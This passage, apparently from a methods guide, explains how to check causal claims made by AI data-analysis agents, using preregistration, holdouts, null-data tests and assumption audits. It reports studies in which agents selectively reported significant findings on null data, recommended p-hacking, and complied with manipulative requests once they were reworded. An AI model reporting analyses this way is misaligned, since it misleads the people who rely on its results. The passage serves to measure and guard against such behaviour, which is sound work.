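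The Finnish researchers considered remaining confounding unlikely if the 95 percent interval for the adjusted ratio included 1. Like a parallel-trends test, this test can miss a large bias when there are few events. An interval from 0.60 to 1.35 would pass, even though it also includes a false reduction of 40 percent. A negative control also can't detect confounders that affect only the main outcome, so a checker should ask whether the suspected confounder would affect the control outcome too.

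Agents can run many of these tests with little effort, which makes selective reporting easier. An agent that runs 20 negative controls and reports only the three that showed no sign of confounding has shown very little, so the list of controls should be written before any of them are run.

### How observational estimates compare with trials

A randomized trial removes confounding by assigning the treatment by chance, so trials can test whether efforts to remove it from observational studies succeed. Those efforts failed in the most famous comparison. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 summary of observational studies in which women taking combined hormone therapy after menopause had 0.66 times other women's risk of coronary heart disease. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a trial with over 16,000 women, found a ratio of 1.29, which indicated harm instead of protection.

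The VanderWeele–Ding E-value for the observational estimate is 2.4. An unmeasured confounder would need risk ratios of about 3.3 with both the exposure and the outcome to move the estimate from 0.66 to 1.29. A careful reader in 1998 might reasonably have doubted that such a strong confounder existed.

Part of the explanation seems to be the studies' design rather than a hidden variable. According to *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, one commonly cited reason is that the studies compared periods of hormone use with periods of non-use, which no actual trial could do. If the therapy causes heart attacks soon after women start it, established users will mostly be women who got through that period safely. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues reanalyzed one of the main observational datasets as if it were a trial, and most of the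 apparent protection disappeared when they compared women who started hormones with women who did not.

Epidemiologists now call this approach target trial emulation. The analyst writes down the trial they would like to run, including who could join, what each group would receive and when follow-up would start, and then builds the closest available comparison from existing records. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), did this for 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. They registered each protocol before analyzing outcomes and tried to balance more than 100 patient characteristics. Four results show how much the success of adjustment varied (each number is a hazard ratio, which compares the rates of an event over time):

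| Trial | Claims data, unadjusted | Claims data, adjusted | Actual trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

In the emulation of LEADER, the unadjusted data suggested 43 percent fewer events, while the trial itself found 13 percent fewer. Adjustment removed most of that difference. In the emulation of PARADIGM-HF, adjustment moved the estimate further from the trial's result. According to the published figures for the 30 emulations with a combined result, adjustment moved the estimate closer to the trial's result in 21 cases, moved it further away in eight, and left it equally far away in one.

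The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.82 across all 32 trials. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design could be matched closely with claims data and 0.53 for the other 16, though Wang and Schneeweiss divided the trials this way after seeing the results. *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials* attributes much of the disagreement to features that are hard to emulate with claims data, such as treatments that start in hospital or take a long time to work.

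The team chose trials that seemed feasible to emulate, so conditions were favourable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 comparisons from 49 studies and found a correlation of only 0.58 between emulation and trial results, rising to 0.83 among the 62 closest emulations. The average ratio between the two was 0.97, so the errors largely cancelled out. That is reassuring about the method overall, but it doesn't show that any single claim is accurate, because errors cancel only across many comparisons.

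A checker can apply the same idea to an agent's report by asking which trial the analysis imitates. If the agent can't say when follow-up starts or what the comparison group receives, the estimate may not correspond to any decision a doctor or legislature could make.

### How well agents choose a design

Most tests of data-analysis agents grade only the final number. Sawarni and colleagues graded the identification separately, using 174 questions on 139 real datasets. GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, named the right general design in 81 percent of cases but got every part of the specification right in only 38 percent. Its most common fault was leaving out a control that the design required (42 cases), while in ten cases it included a control that would bias the estimate.

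The 38 percent figure makes the model look somewhat worse than it was, because in 28 regression discontinuity questions it named the right design but gave the estimand a different technical label from the reference answer. A more serious mistake occurred 24 times, in questions about home visits to infants. The description listed 25 background variables and did not mention random assignment, but the model treated the data as a randomized trial and did not adjust for any variables.

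Even so, 83 percent of the model's estimates fell within the reference answer's 95 percent interval. A wrong design can give nearly the right number when the confounding in that dataset is weak, so a plausible estimate is poor evidence that the agent reasoned correctly.

Newer models are much better at parts of checking for confounding. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve agents invented stories with matching data, so only the graders knew the true causal structure. Every agent could extract the causal graph from a story almost perfectly. They differed in whether they could tell when the data could not answer the question. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identified when the graph did not support that, usually because of an instrument.

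In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and an unmeasured property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is a valid instrument, but without further assumptions it cannot give the average effect of irrigation across all farms, so the correct answer is to decline. Models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 96 percent of its discrete answers correct on a realistic exam and 90 percent on a harder one. All the models' 95 percent intervals missed the truth too often, mostly because they were too narrow. The stories described the causal graph in words, which a real dataset does not include.

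Agents often fail to identify and fix the cause of a problem even when they can run experiments. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of simulated production systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, and gave them 15 experiments to find out why output had fallen. To pass, an agent had to recommend a repair that worked and explain the cause correctly. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 percent of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. No model repaired more than 6 percent of the systems in which the drop in output had two independent causes.

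A simple script ranked the controls by their correlation with output, tested them in that order, and repaired nearly as many systems as the best agent. Agents that found a working repair explained it correctly only 55 percent of the time. So when an intervention works, that is good evidence that it has a causal effect, but much weaker evidence that the agent has explained the mechanism correctly.

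### The LaLonde test

Economists often use a 1970s job-training experiment, made famous by Robert LaLonde, as a source of real data with a known answer. The experiment showed that training raised annual earnings by $1,794. To create a test, researchers replace the experiment's control group with people from one of two ordinary surveys. The trainees were much poorer than the survey participants, so a plain comparison makes training appear to have reduced earnings by $15,205 with one survey and by $8,498 with the other. An analyst passes by estimating an effect close to $1,794.

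A language model tested this way may have already read the answer. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) disguised the data by resampling it, renaming the columns and adding a known amount to the trainees' earnings. A model relying on memorized results would keep answering with the famous figure of $1,794. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the data, its estimates instead rose by about 80 cents for every dollar added and were almost never close to $1,794.

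When the model wrote its own code, its errors were often larger than the effect, even when it analyzed the data honestly and was told to use a suitable modern method. It did better with oci-agent, a Netflix workflow that supplies tested code and fixed diagnostics. The median error was then 19 percent with the easier comparison group and 52 percent (about $930) with the harder one.

The workflow also includes a second model role, a critic that checks whether the estimate is fit to use. The critic rejected the harder comparison in 19 of the 20 repetitions because too few survey participants resembled the trainees. This is probably the test's most useful result. Adjustment needs overlap, meaning that each kind of treated person has untreated counterparts, and a lack of overlap is visible in the data, unlike hidden confounding.

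The same problem arose in Netflix's own work. An agent without the workflow used a defensible regression to estimate how much a new type of entertainment helped to keep subscribers, and wrote a polished report. With the workflow, the estimate was only a quarter as large. Early users differed so much from everyone else that the workflow had to drop most of the extreme cases. Chou and colleagues attribute the gap between the estimates to these early users, but nobody knows the true effect. Dropping cases also changes the population that the estimate describes, so a checker should make sure that the report's conclusion describes the same population.

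### Automated audits of the assumptions

Another model can check whether a report supports its assumptions. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built ARGUS, which audits difference-in-differences studies of policies such as carbon prices. For each of eleven points, including spillovers between regions and other policies introduced at the same time, it searches the paper for evidence and rates the risk, or abstains if it finds nothing relevant.

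The test of ARGUS used a short artificial study with adequate evidence on all eleven points, then planted one flaw at a time. ARGUS found eight of the eleven flaws, and a keyword search found two. The three flaws ARGUS missed were deleted sections, so it found no evidence to assess and abstained. A simpler version that gave the model the whole text and asked about each point separately found all eleven.

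ARGUS had more trouble with real papers, abstaining on about 40 percent of the points in 26 economics papers. Two human readers labelled five of the papers. Of the 33 ratings ARGUS gave on those five, 25 were more severe than the readers' and none was less severe. Often it had retrieved the wrong passage and marked the evidence as missing. These results come from GPT-4o, a very old model by now. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the system on real climate-policy papers.

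This kind of audit assesses what a report contains, so an agent could pass it with a well-written paragraph about a false assumption. The audit works better as a source of questions. A checker can ask about one assumption at a time, with the full report in view, and request the missing evidence wherever a rating is high.

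## Fixing the analysis and holding back data before the run

An agent can choose a sound study design and still try dozens of specifications before it reports one. Two controls can limit this search, though neither removes confounding. One is preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis and the analysis before the agent sees the data that will test its claim. The other is a holdout, which is data that the checker keeps from the agent until the agent has committed to a claim and an analysis.

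### What a preregistration for an agent must fix

A preregistration for a human study usually names the hypothesis, the sample, the outcome and the statistical test. When an agent does the analysis, people can also change the result by changing the agent. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template that covers such choices. It is meant for experiments in which language models replace human participants, for example in economic games, but most of it also suits agents that analyze data. For the New Jersey minimum-wage data, a plan might include:

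| What to fix | Example | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and settings, not just the product name | Someone tries several models and keeps the best result |
| Prompt | The full text, word for word, and every file the agent can read | Someone rewords the prompt until the result is significant |
| Tools | R and the survey files, with no internet access | The agent looks up the published answer |
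| Number of runs | Five, with the median estimate as the result | Someone reports the best of the five |
| Stopping rule | Each run ends after 200 commands | The agent continues until it finds something |
| Failed runs | One repeat if the software crashes before giving an estimate, and a report of every failure | Someone discards an unwelcome result as a failure |

The number of runs matters for the same reason as the number of tests. Reporting the best of five independent runs would raise the chance of a false positive from 5 to 23 percent.

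Researchers often forget to plan for failed runs. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) reports a study with 15 planned runs, one of which needed repeated attempts. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers recorded a rule that another failure would count as missing data. The fifth attempt failed, so the main comparison lost the largest of the study's five subjects. Recording the rule was good practice, but writing it before the first attempt would have left less room for choice.

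Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, since they may have registered a prompt because it produced the pattern they wanted. Researchers can also move the boundary between pilot and test later. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) froze its agent after a pilot run but, after seeing the next three runs, amended the plan to count the pilot as the first run. It disclosed the change, so readers can judge whether it matters.

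### The argument from low cost and high flexibility

Vaccaro argues that researchers running experiments on AI agents can easily search for a version that gives the result they want, because these experiments leave many choices and are easy to repeat. Experiments on people also leave many choices, but each new version takes money and time. Standard tests of machine-learning models are easy to repeat, but their fixed data and scoring leave few choices.

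To demonstrate this, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test of whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of a number seen beforehand to pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from below zero to above 1 on an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could have picked versions to support almost any conclusion.

Some economists doubt that preregistration has much benefit when anyone can repeat the experiment for a dollar in 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration replaces the restraint that cost used to provide. Reanalyzing published studies is also nearly free, yet registries for such reviews are now widely accepted.

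The same argument applies to agents that analyze data. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help a company compare versions of a product. Analysts' time used to limit how many metrics and time windows they could try, but trying another now takes one request and a few seconds. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, for example by removing the readings from unfavourable days.

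### Whether preregistration works for people

The need for preregistration is clearer than the evidence that it works. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) compared 300 preregistrations with the resulting papers and found departures from the plan in six elements of the studies, including the outcome measures, data collection and statistical model. Papers often failed to follow the plan or to explain the departure.

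They also matched 193 preregistered studies with similar ones that had no preregistration. If preregistration prevented p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have had fewer significant results and smaller effects, but they had neither. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 compared with 537. Larger samples detect more real effects, so preregistration could have reduced p-hacking somewhat without lowering the share of significant results. The estimate was also imprecise. Still, these results give little reason to treat a preregistration badge as a guarantee.

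Vaccaro cites more favourable studies, in which preregistered work had smaller effects and more null results. Some of that evidence comes from registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and accepts the study before the results exist. Early acceptance also removes much of the incentive to search for significance. Maziarz argues that ordinary preregistration leaves that incentive in place, and that researchers can p-hack first and then register what worked. An agent with a public dataset would need only minutes to do this.

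Software can at least stop an agent from departing from its plan unnoticed. In *CONFIRM* (2026), a system for brain-imaging research, the agent writes its plan in a fixed format. The system then locks the plan and computes a hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the text. Fixed scripts read the outcome data and run the analysis only after that.

A hash doesn't prove when someone wrote the plan. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) calls its plans "pre-specified" rather than preregistered because the researchers had hashed them but not filed them with a public registry. A registry supplies a reliable date, but it doesn't show that nobody had already analyzed the data.

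### Preregistering for the next model

Researchers can rule out an earlier search by committing to a procedure before the test material exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies this to studies that use language models to produce or label data. The researcher finalizes the procedure using current models, registers it with a precise rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

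They tested the idea on 20 models from four companies, using 11 configurations (combinations of prompts and settings) and two tasks with known answers. In one task, the models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The true share was presumably zero, so a configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3 percent as AI. In the other, the models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day was lower about half the time, so 53 percent or more counted as a hack. The last row below comes from a count of the published results:

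| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Carried over | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Hacks as a share of all valid results | 12% | 24% |

The table combines results from before and after Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. Over the whole period, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

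In the food-diary task, a configuration that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next (27 percent compared with 24). Most of these hacks were probably small fluctuations, since a result from 100 diaries must reach 59 percent to be significant. In the peer-review task, hacks carried over between models about twice as often as the overall rate would suggest, so some of those configurations probably biased several models.

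The protocol also worked fairly well against a researcher who deliberately registered the most promising hack, which still failed at least 60 percent of the time. The protocol detected real effects about as often as a repeat on the same model did. Waiting for a newer model would not be enough alone, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration.

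When an agent analyzes existing data, the equivalent protection is to register its script for the next release of the data, such as a survey's next wave. A new model does not change a chance pattern in the New Jersey survey, and a saved script gives the same p-value whichever model wrote it. If the analysis includes a labelling step, such as sorting news articles by topic, the next-model protocol applies directly to that step, because a new model produces new labels.

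### Splitting the data

If no new data are coming, the checker can hold back part of what exists:

1. A person divides the data at random, keeping related records together, such as all visits by one patient or both survey rounds for one restaurant.
2. The person stores one part where the agent cannot reach it and turns off the agent's internet access.
3. The agent explores the other part freely, then commits to a claim, a predicted sign and the code.
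4. The person runs that code once on the sealed part and reports the result, whatever it is.

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, used a holdout from a later period instead of a random one. Claude Code searched for better ways to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area, using data up to 2016. Three searches tried 661 methods in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017–2025 only after the searches had ended, then scored each winner once. The numbers show the forecast error relative to a simple average of the forecasts, so lower is better:

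| | Search data | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Search 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Search 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three improvements shrank on the holdout, which covered only 36 quarters. The third disappeared, and the other two were not statistically significant. Shin tested forecasts rather than causal claims, but a search for a significant effect can overfit in the same way.

A split can fail if the same record appears under different names in both the test set and the data the agent explores. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) fixed one test set before the agent explored, but 26.7 percent of the galaxies in that set also occurred in the agent's data because the sources overlapped. Removing the duplicates hardly changed the results.

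The code may also crash on the sealed data, which gives the agent an excuse to revise the code. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a system that makes the agent's method read-only before the test. The agent first gets five turns to fix problems such as missing packages without changing the method. If those fail, it gets three more turns in which it can edit the method but still can't see the test data. The system flags these three turns in the log.

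The main cost of splitting is statistical power. Suppose a test on all the data has 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. The true effect is then about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. With half the data, the standard error is √2 times as large:

2.80 / √2 = 1.98

That is barely above the threshold of 1.96, so the power falls to about 51 percent. Holding back more data helps the final test but leaves the agent less to explore:

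| Share held back | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the final test | 34% | 51% | 65% | 71% |

Because the agent has already committed to the sign of the effect, the checker can plan a one-sided test, which raises the power on half the data to 63 percent.

Even at 51 percent power, a significant result on the sealed half multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 10 (0.51 / 0.05). The factor was 16 for a fixed test on all the data and less than 2 for the agent that searched freely. But the loss of power can be severe for a small study. If the true effect in New Jersey equalled Card and Krueger's estimate, a test on half of their restaurants would have only about a 30 percent chance of a significant result.

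A successful test on the sealed half is also no evidence of parallel trends, because both halves come from the same two states in the same year.

### Why repeated feedback uses up a holdout

An agent that fails on the holdout may revise its analysis and try again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used pure noise to show why this is dangerous. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, and held out half of the records. Because the labels were random, no rule could have a true accuracy above 50 percent.

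Their simulated analyst kept variables that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined 500 of them into one rule. The rule was over 63 percent accurate on the holdout. Each check had revealed whether a variable happened to match the holdout labels. One chance match raises the rule's holdout accuracy only slightly, but the effects of 500 add up. An agent that sees a new holdout p-value after every revision can overfit the holdout in the same way.

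Their solution, Thresholdout, limits what each answer reveals about the holdout data. The agent submits a quantity, such as the accuracy of a rule, and a program compares its value on the agent's half of the data with its value on the holdout half. If the values differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the one from the agent's half, so the agent learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout value with random noise added. After a fixed number of such answers, it stops responding. This prevented the false 63 percent result, and when 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst still found a useful rule.

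With the constants in the proof, the mathematical guarantee requires about 1.4 million records to answer 100 questions to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence on a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments than the proof requires, so smaller holdouts may work in practice, but without the guarantee.

For most studies, a simpler rule is safer. The checker allows at most k attempts, tells the agent only "fail" after each unsuccessful one, and stops at the first success. Because the agent learns so little from this feedback, testing each attempt at 0.05/k keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5 percent. With three attempts, each p-value must be below 0.017, which lowers the power of a single attempt from 51 to about 34 percent.

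### The cost in flexibility

Gunsilius and colleagues object that specifying the whole analysis in advance would remove the flexibility that makes agents useful, and that splitting the data would also limit that flexibility. They prefer to let the agent search freely and correct the p-value afterwards.

A two-stage plan answers much of this objection. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a proposal in which researchers commit to the problem, the variables and the measures of success before they look at any correlations. They commit to a model only after they finish searching, but before they open the test data. For a causal claim, the first stage could fix the estimand and the causal graph, and the second could fix the code. Vaccaro would also allow rules that adapt the plan to early results, as long as researchers write them in advance.

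With millions of insurance records, holding back data leaves the agent almost all of its freedom and has little downside. The objection is much stronger with 410 restaurants, because the agent would have too little data for both the search and the test.

### Data the model may already know

A second objection is that the model may have already seen the sealed part of a public dataset during training. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old, had memorized many popular datasets word for word. Memorization was more likely to appear when the column names were meaningful.

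A checker can test whether a model has already seen a dataset. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) proposes asking the model to complete records or recognize real ones, then comparing its success with that of simple programs that have never seen the data. *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that models could recall overall statistics about public datasets but not individual records.

Even overall statistics can spoil a holdout. Card and Krueger's published estimate includes the restaurants in both halves of any split, so an agent that remembers it already knows which sign to predict. Disguising the data, as Chou and colleagues did with the LaLonde data, can help, but a question about New Jersey's minimum wage in 1992 still identifies the study.

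The safest holdout uses data from after the model's training. Shin's holdout ended in 2025 and the agent used a model from 2026, so Shin warns that the model's training may have included information about the holdout period. A human economist who has read the literature has the same problem. For a well-known dataset, a holdout can still expose overfitting during the agent's search, but a checker should not count a success on it as independent evidence for the claim.

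## Testing the agent on data whose answer is known

A checker can measure how often a particular agent, given a particular request, reports effects that do not exist, even before there is a real claim to assess. The checker runs the agent many times on data with a known answer and counts its mistakes. Preregistration and a holdout limit the search in one study, but they don't measure this error rate.

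### How to build the test

Null data are data in which the true effect is zero because someone built or shuffled them that way. There are three common ways to make them, and a fourth method adds an effect of known size:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the treatment | Reassign the treatment labels at random within a real dataset | Removes confounding along with the effect |
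| Insert a placebo treatment | Add a random column and describe it to the agent as a treatment | The invented treatment has to sound plausible |
| Simulate zero effects | Write a program that generates every variable, with no link from treatment to outcome | Simulated data are tidier than real data |
| Plant an effect | Add a known amount to the outcomes of treated people in null data | A uniform effect may be easier to find than a real one |

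To shuffle the New Jersey survey, a checker would randomly assign the 331 New Jersey labels and 79 Pennsylvania labels to the 410 restaurants. Each restaurant keeps its own employment figures, so the noise is real, but the labels are no longer related to where the restaurants are.

The checker should shuffle treatment labels the same way the treatment was assigned. If a trial randomized people within each of four sites, the checker shuffles within each site. A minimum wage covers a whole state, so shuffling labels among individual restaurants ignores anything that affected all the restaurants in one state, and the measured error rate may be too low.

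A low error rate on shuffled data is also no evidence that the agent can handle confounding. Testing this ability requires data with a known confounder, as in the LaLonde test.

Everything else should match real use, including the model, the prompt, the tools and the codebook (the document that describes the variables). Any numbers in the codebook have to fit the altered data. In early experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents noticed when the codebook and the data disagreed, and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile them. Each run also needs a fresh shuffle, because the results of 100 runs on one shuffled dataset would mostly reflect chance patterns in that shuffle.

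The benchmark is 5 percent, the false-positive rate of a valid test fixed in advance. In 20 runs, such a test would produce three or more false positives about 8 percent of the time, so a checker should require at least four before concluding that the agent's rate is higher. An agent with a true rate of 20 percent would produce that many only 59 percent of the time. With 100 runs, the threshold is ten, and the same agent would almost certainly reach it.

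The checker also has to count missed effects, because an agent that never reports anything has no false positives. Suppose an agent reports a significant effect in 12 of 100 null datasets and finds the planted effect in 70 of 100 datasets that contain one. A significant finding then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by about 5.8 (0.70 / 0.12), compared with 16 for a fixed test with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false positive rate. If one hypothesis in ten is true, about 39 percent of this agent's significant findings would be true. This estimate is rough, because 12 false positives in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from 6 to 20 percent.

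### Asking for one compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from a trial of an employment-support programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants at four sites, with half the participants randomly assigned to the programme. It included nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme affected none of these outcomes.

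The codebook required a linear regression of an outcome on the treatment, but the agent chose the outcome, the follow-up, the group of participants and the control variables. According to the prompt, which never mentioned significance, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. The agent was invited to explore, but also asked to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

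| Model | Usable reports | Lead finding significant | Significant, with no concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 54% | 19% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. A model judge read the first 800 characters of each report, with the statistics hidden, and looked for a concrete reason to doubt the finding. Calling the finding exploratory did not count as one. By this stricter measure, the two Claude models did much better than the two GPT models, although even 19 percent is nearly four times the benchmark.

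The agents could almost always find a significant result. Nine outcomes at two times give 18 tests, and subgroups add many more. In the reports that led with a significant finding, the median self-reported number of tests was 90 for GPT-6-Luna and 378 for Claude Opus 5.5. With 90 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 99 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the most tests but had the lowest error rate, so the differences between models probably come more from which results they chose to report than from how many tests they ran.

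Faulty statistics were not the cause either. Each agent had saved a script that ran only its chosen analysis. When the researchers ran scripts from a companion experiment on new datasets with no effect, the scripts gave significant results 4.1 to 5.9 percent of the time, as a valid test should. A checker can use the same method to tell a faulty test from selective reporting. If the saved script gives significant results too often on new null data, the test is wrong. If it does not, but the agent's reports are usually significant, the agent is selecting which analysis to report.

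Three of the four models corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple tests, and GPT-6-Luna corrected 58 percent. However, the corrected p-value appeared in the opening of only 7 to 25 percent of these reports, depending on the model. Someone who reads only the first paragraph would usually see an uncorrected result.

To check that simulated data were not the problem, the researchers repeated the experiment on three published economics studies:

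- For a workplace wellness programme, they shuffled which employees had been eligible.
- For a video that taught working mothers about the long-run financial effects of their employment choices, they shuffled who had watched it.
- For a survey on ethical consumption, they invented an information module and assigned it at random.

They removed identifying details, renamed the variables and changed the years so that a model could not recall the published results. They also left out the studies' preregistration plans, which would have limited the agent's choices. GPT-6-Luna, the only model they tested this way, reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 datasets.

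### When the agent looks for a real effect

The companion experiment planted an effect in the simulated trial. The programme now raised employment after 12 months by either 6.2 or 9.6 percentage points, which also changed hours, earnings and training enrolment at that follow-up. GPT-6-Luna received the same prompt as before:

| | No effect | 6.2 points | 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test of employment at 12 months is significant | 5% | 79% | 99% |
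| Agent's lead finding is significant | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent's lead outcome is one the programme changed | none | 88% | 99% |
| Agent's analysis is significant on new data | 4–6% | 68% | 98% |

The agent reports a significant finding almost as often when there is no effect as when there is one, so its apparently perfect detection of effects in the second row is misleading on its own. In 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, it led with an outcome that the programme had not changed. A checker who counted every significant result as a success would have scored those 12 false findings as correct.

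The last row is a better measure of how well the agent chooses. At the smaller effect, its analyses had 68 percent power on new data, compared with 79 percent for the fixed test. That is a modest loss, given that nobody had told the agent which outcome to test. The agent is quite good at finding the right outcome when there is a real effect, but when there is no effect, it does not report that it found nothing.

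### How much the request matters

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring evidence on agents and p-hacking. They gave two coding agents the data from four published studies that had found no significant effect. They worded the request in eight ways and ran each combination of agent, study and wording ten times, for a total of 640 sessions. Under ordinary prompts, the agents inflated the results very little. When the prompt openly asked them to manipulate the analysis, the agents refused. But when the researchers reworded that request so that it no longer sounded like misconduct, the agents complied and searched for a favourable result.

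Several differences between the two tasks may explain why these findings seem to contradict a false-positive rate of 54 to 98 percent. A published study's question already names the treatment and the outcome, so the agent has a natural analysis to report even if the result is dull. The simulated trial had 18 candidate results with no default, so the agent could produce a false positive just by picking one that was significant by chance. To make a single null result significant, an agent may have to distort the analysis considerably.

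The requests also differed. An honest manager might ask for a compelling and defensible finding, so an agent has no reason to refuse, but this request can affect the statistics in much the same way as a request to p-hack. Refusals protect against users who state a bad intention, but much of the pressure on a real analysis comes from people with no bad intentions.

Claude Sonnet 5.5's behavior depended heavily on the setting. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave agents the real New Jersey minimum-wage data and asked them to lead with the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses they could justify. By a keyword count, Sonnet declined to do so in 97 percent of its sessions, often explaining that the smallest of many p-values would overstate the evidence. GPT-6-Luna declined in 3 of 3,000 sessions and GPT-6.1-Sol in none. But Sonnet led with a false significant finding in 74 of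 the 100 simulated trials. It may have been able to decline in the New Jersey case because the question suggested a main analysis.

GPT-6-Luna had the opposite pattern. It was hardly affected when researchers gave it a political stance and a matching question, but it produced significant findings in 98 percent of null datasets when asked for something compelling. A checker therefore cannot assume that an agent resistant to one kind of pressure will resist another.

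Published null results are also imperfect test material. The original study may have missed a real effect, in which case an agent that reports one is right. The model may have read the paper, too. With only ten sessions per combination, the true rate of significant results could be as high as 26 percent even if none of the sessions gave one.

The test should use the exact prompt that people will use, along with a pushier version that a hurried colleague might write. Running a narrow prompt and an open one on the same null datasets would show how much of the error rate comes from the freedom to choose an outcome. If the error rate is 6 percent with the narrow prompt and 80 percent with the open one, the checker can accept p-values from the narrow prompt and treat findings from the open one as hypotheses.

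### Comparing answers on real and shuffled data

The tests so far have measured how an agent behaves in general. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent's answer to a specific question by running the agent many times on the real data and many times on a shuffled copy. If the two sets of answers look alike, the agent's conclusion does not depend on the data.

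They used 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model that is now well behind current ones. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). To create null data, they shuffled every column independently. They also made one small change in each run that should not affect a careful analyst:

- adding irrelevant variables
- replacing the variable names with generic labels
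- swapping the variable names while leaving their descriptions intact
- starting the question with a strong belief that the answer is yes
- starting it with a strong belief that the answer is no

With 20 runs for each change, every dataset had 100 answers from real data and 100 from shuffled data. Two checks then summarize them. The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check measures how much the two distributions of answers have in common:

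overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_null are the densities of the answers on real and shuffled data. Suppose 10 percent of the answers on real data are low, 30 percent are middling and 60 percent are high, while on shuffled data the shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent. Adding the smaller share in each group gives 10 + 30 + 10 = 50 percent, or an overlap of 0.5. An overlap of 0 means the two distributions are separate, and 1 means they are identical. The researchers required an overlap below 0.2.

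| Question | Average, shuffled data | Average, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do hurricanes with feminine names lead to fewer precautions? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
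| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |

Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and the schools dataset passed only the Yes check. Each of the 11 questions got a yes in at least one run, so a person who ran the agent once could have received a confident yes to any of them.

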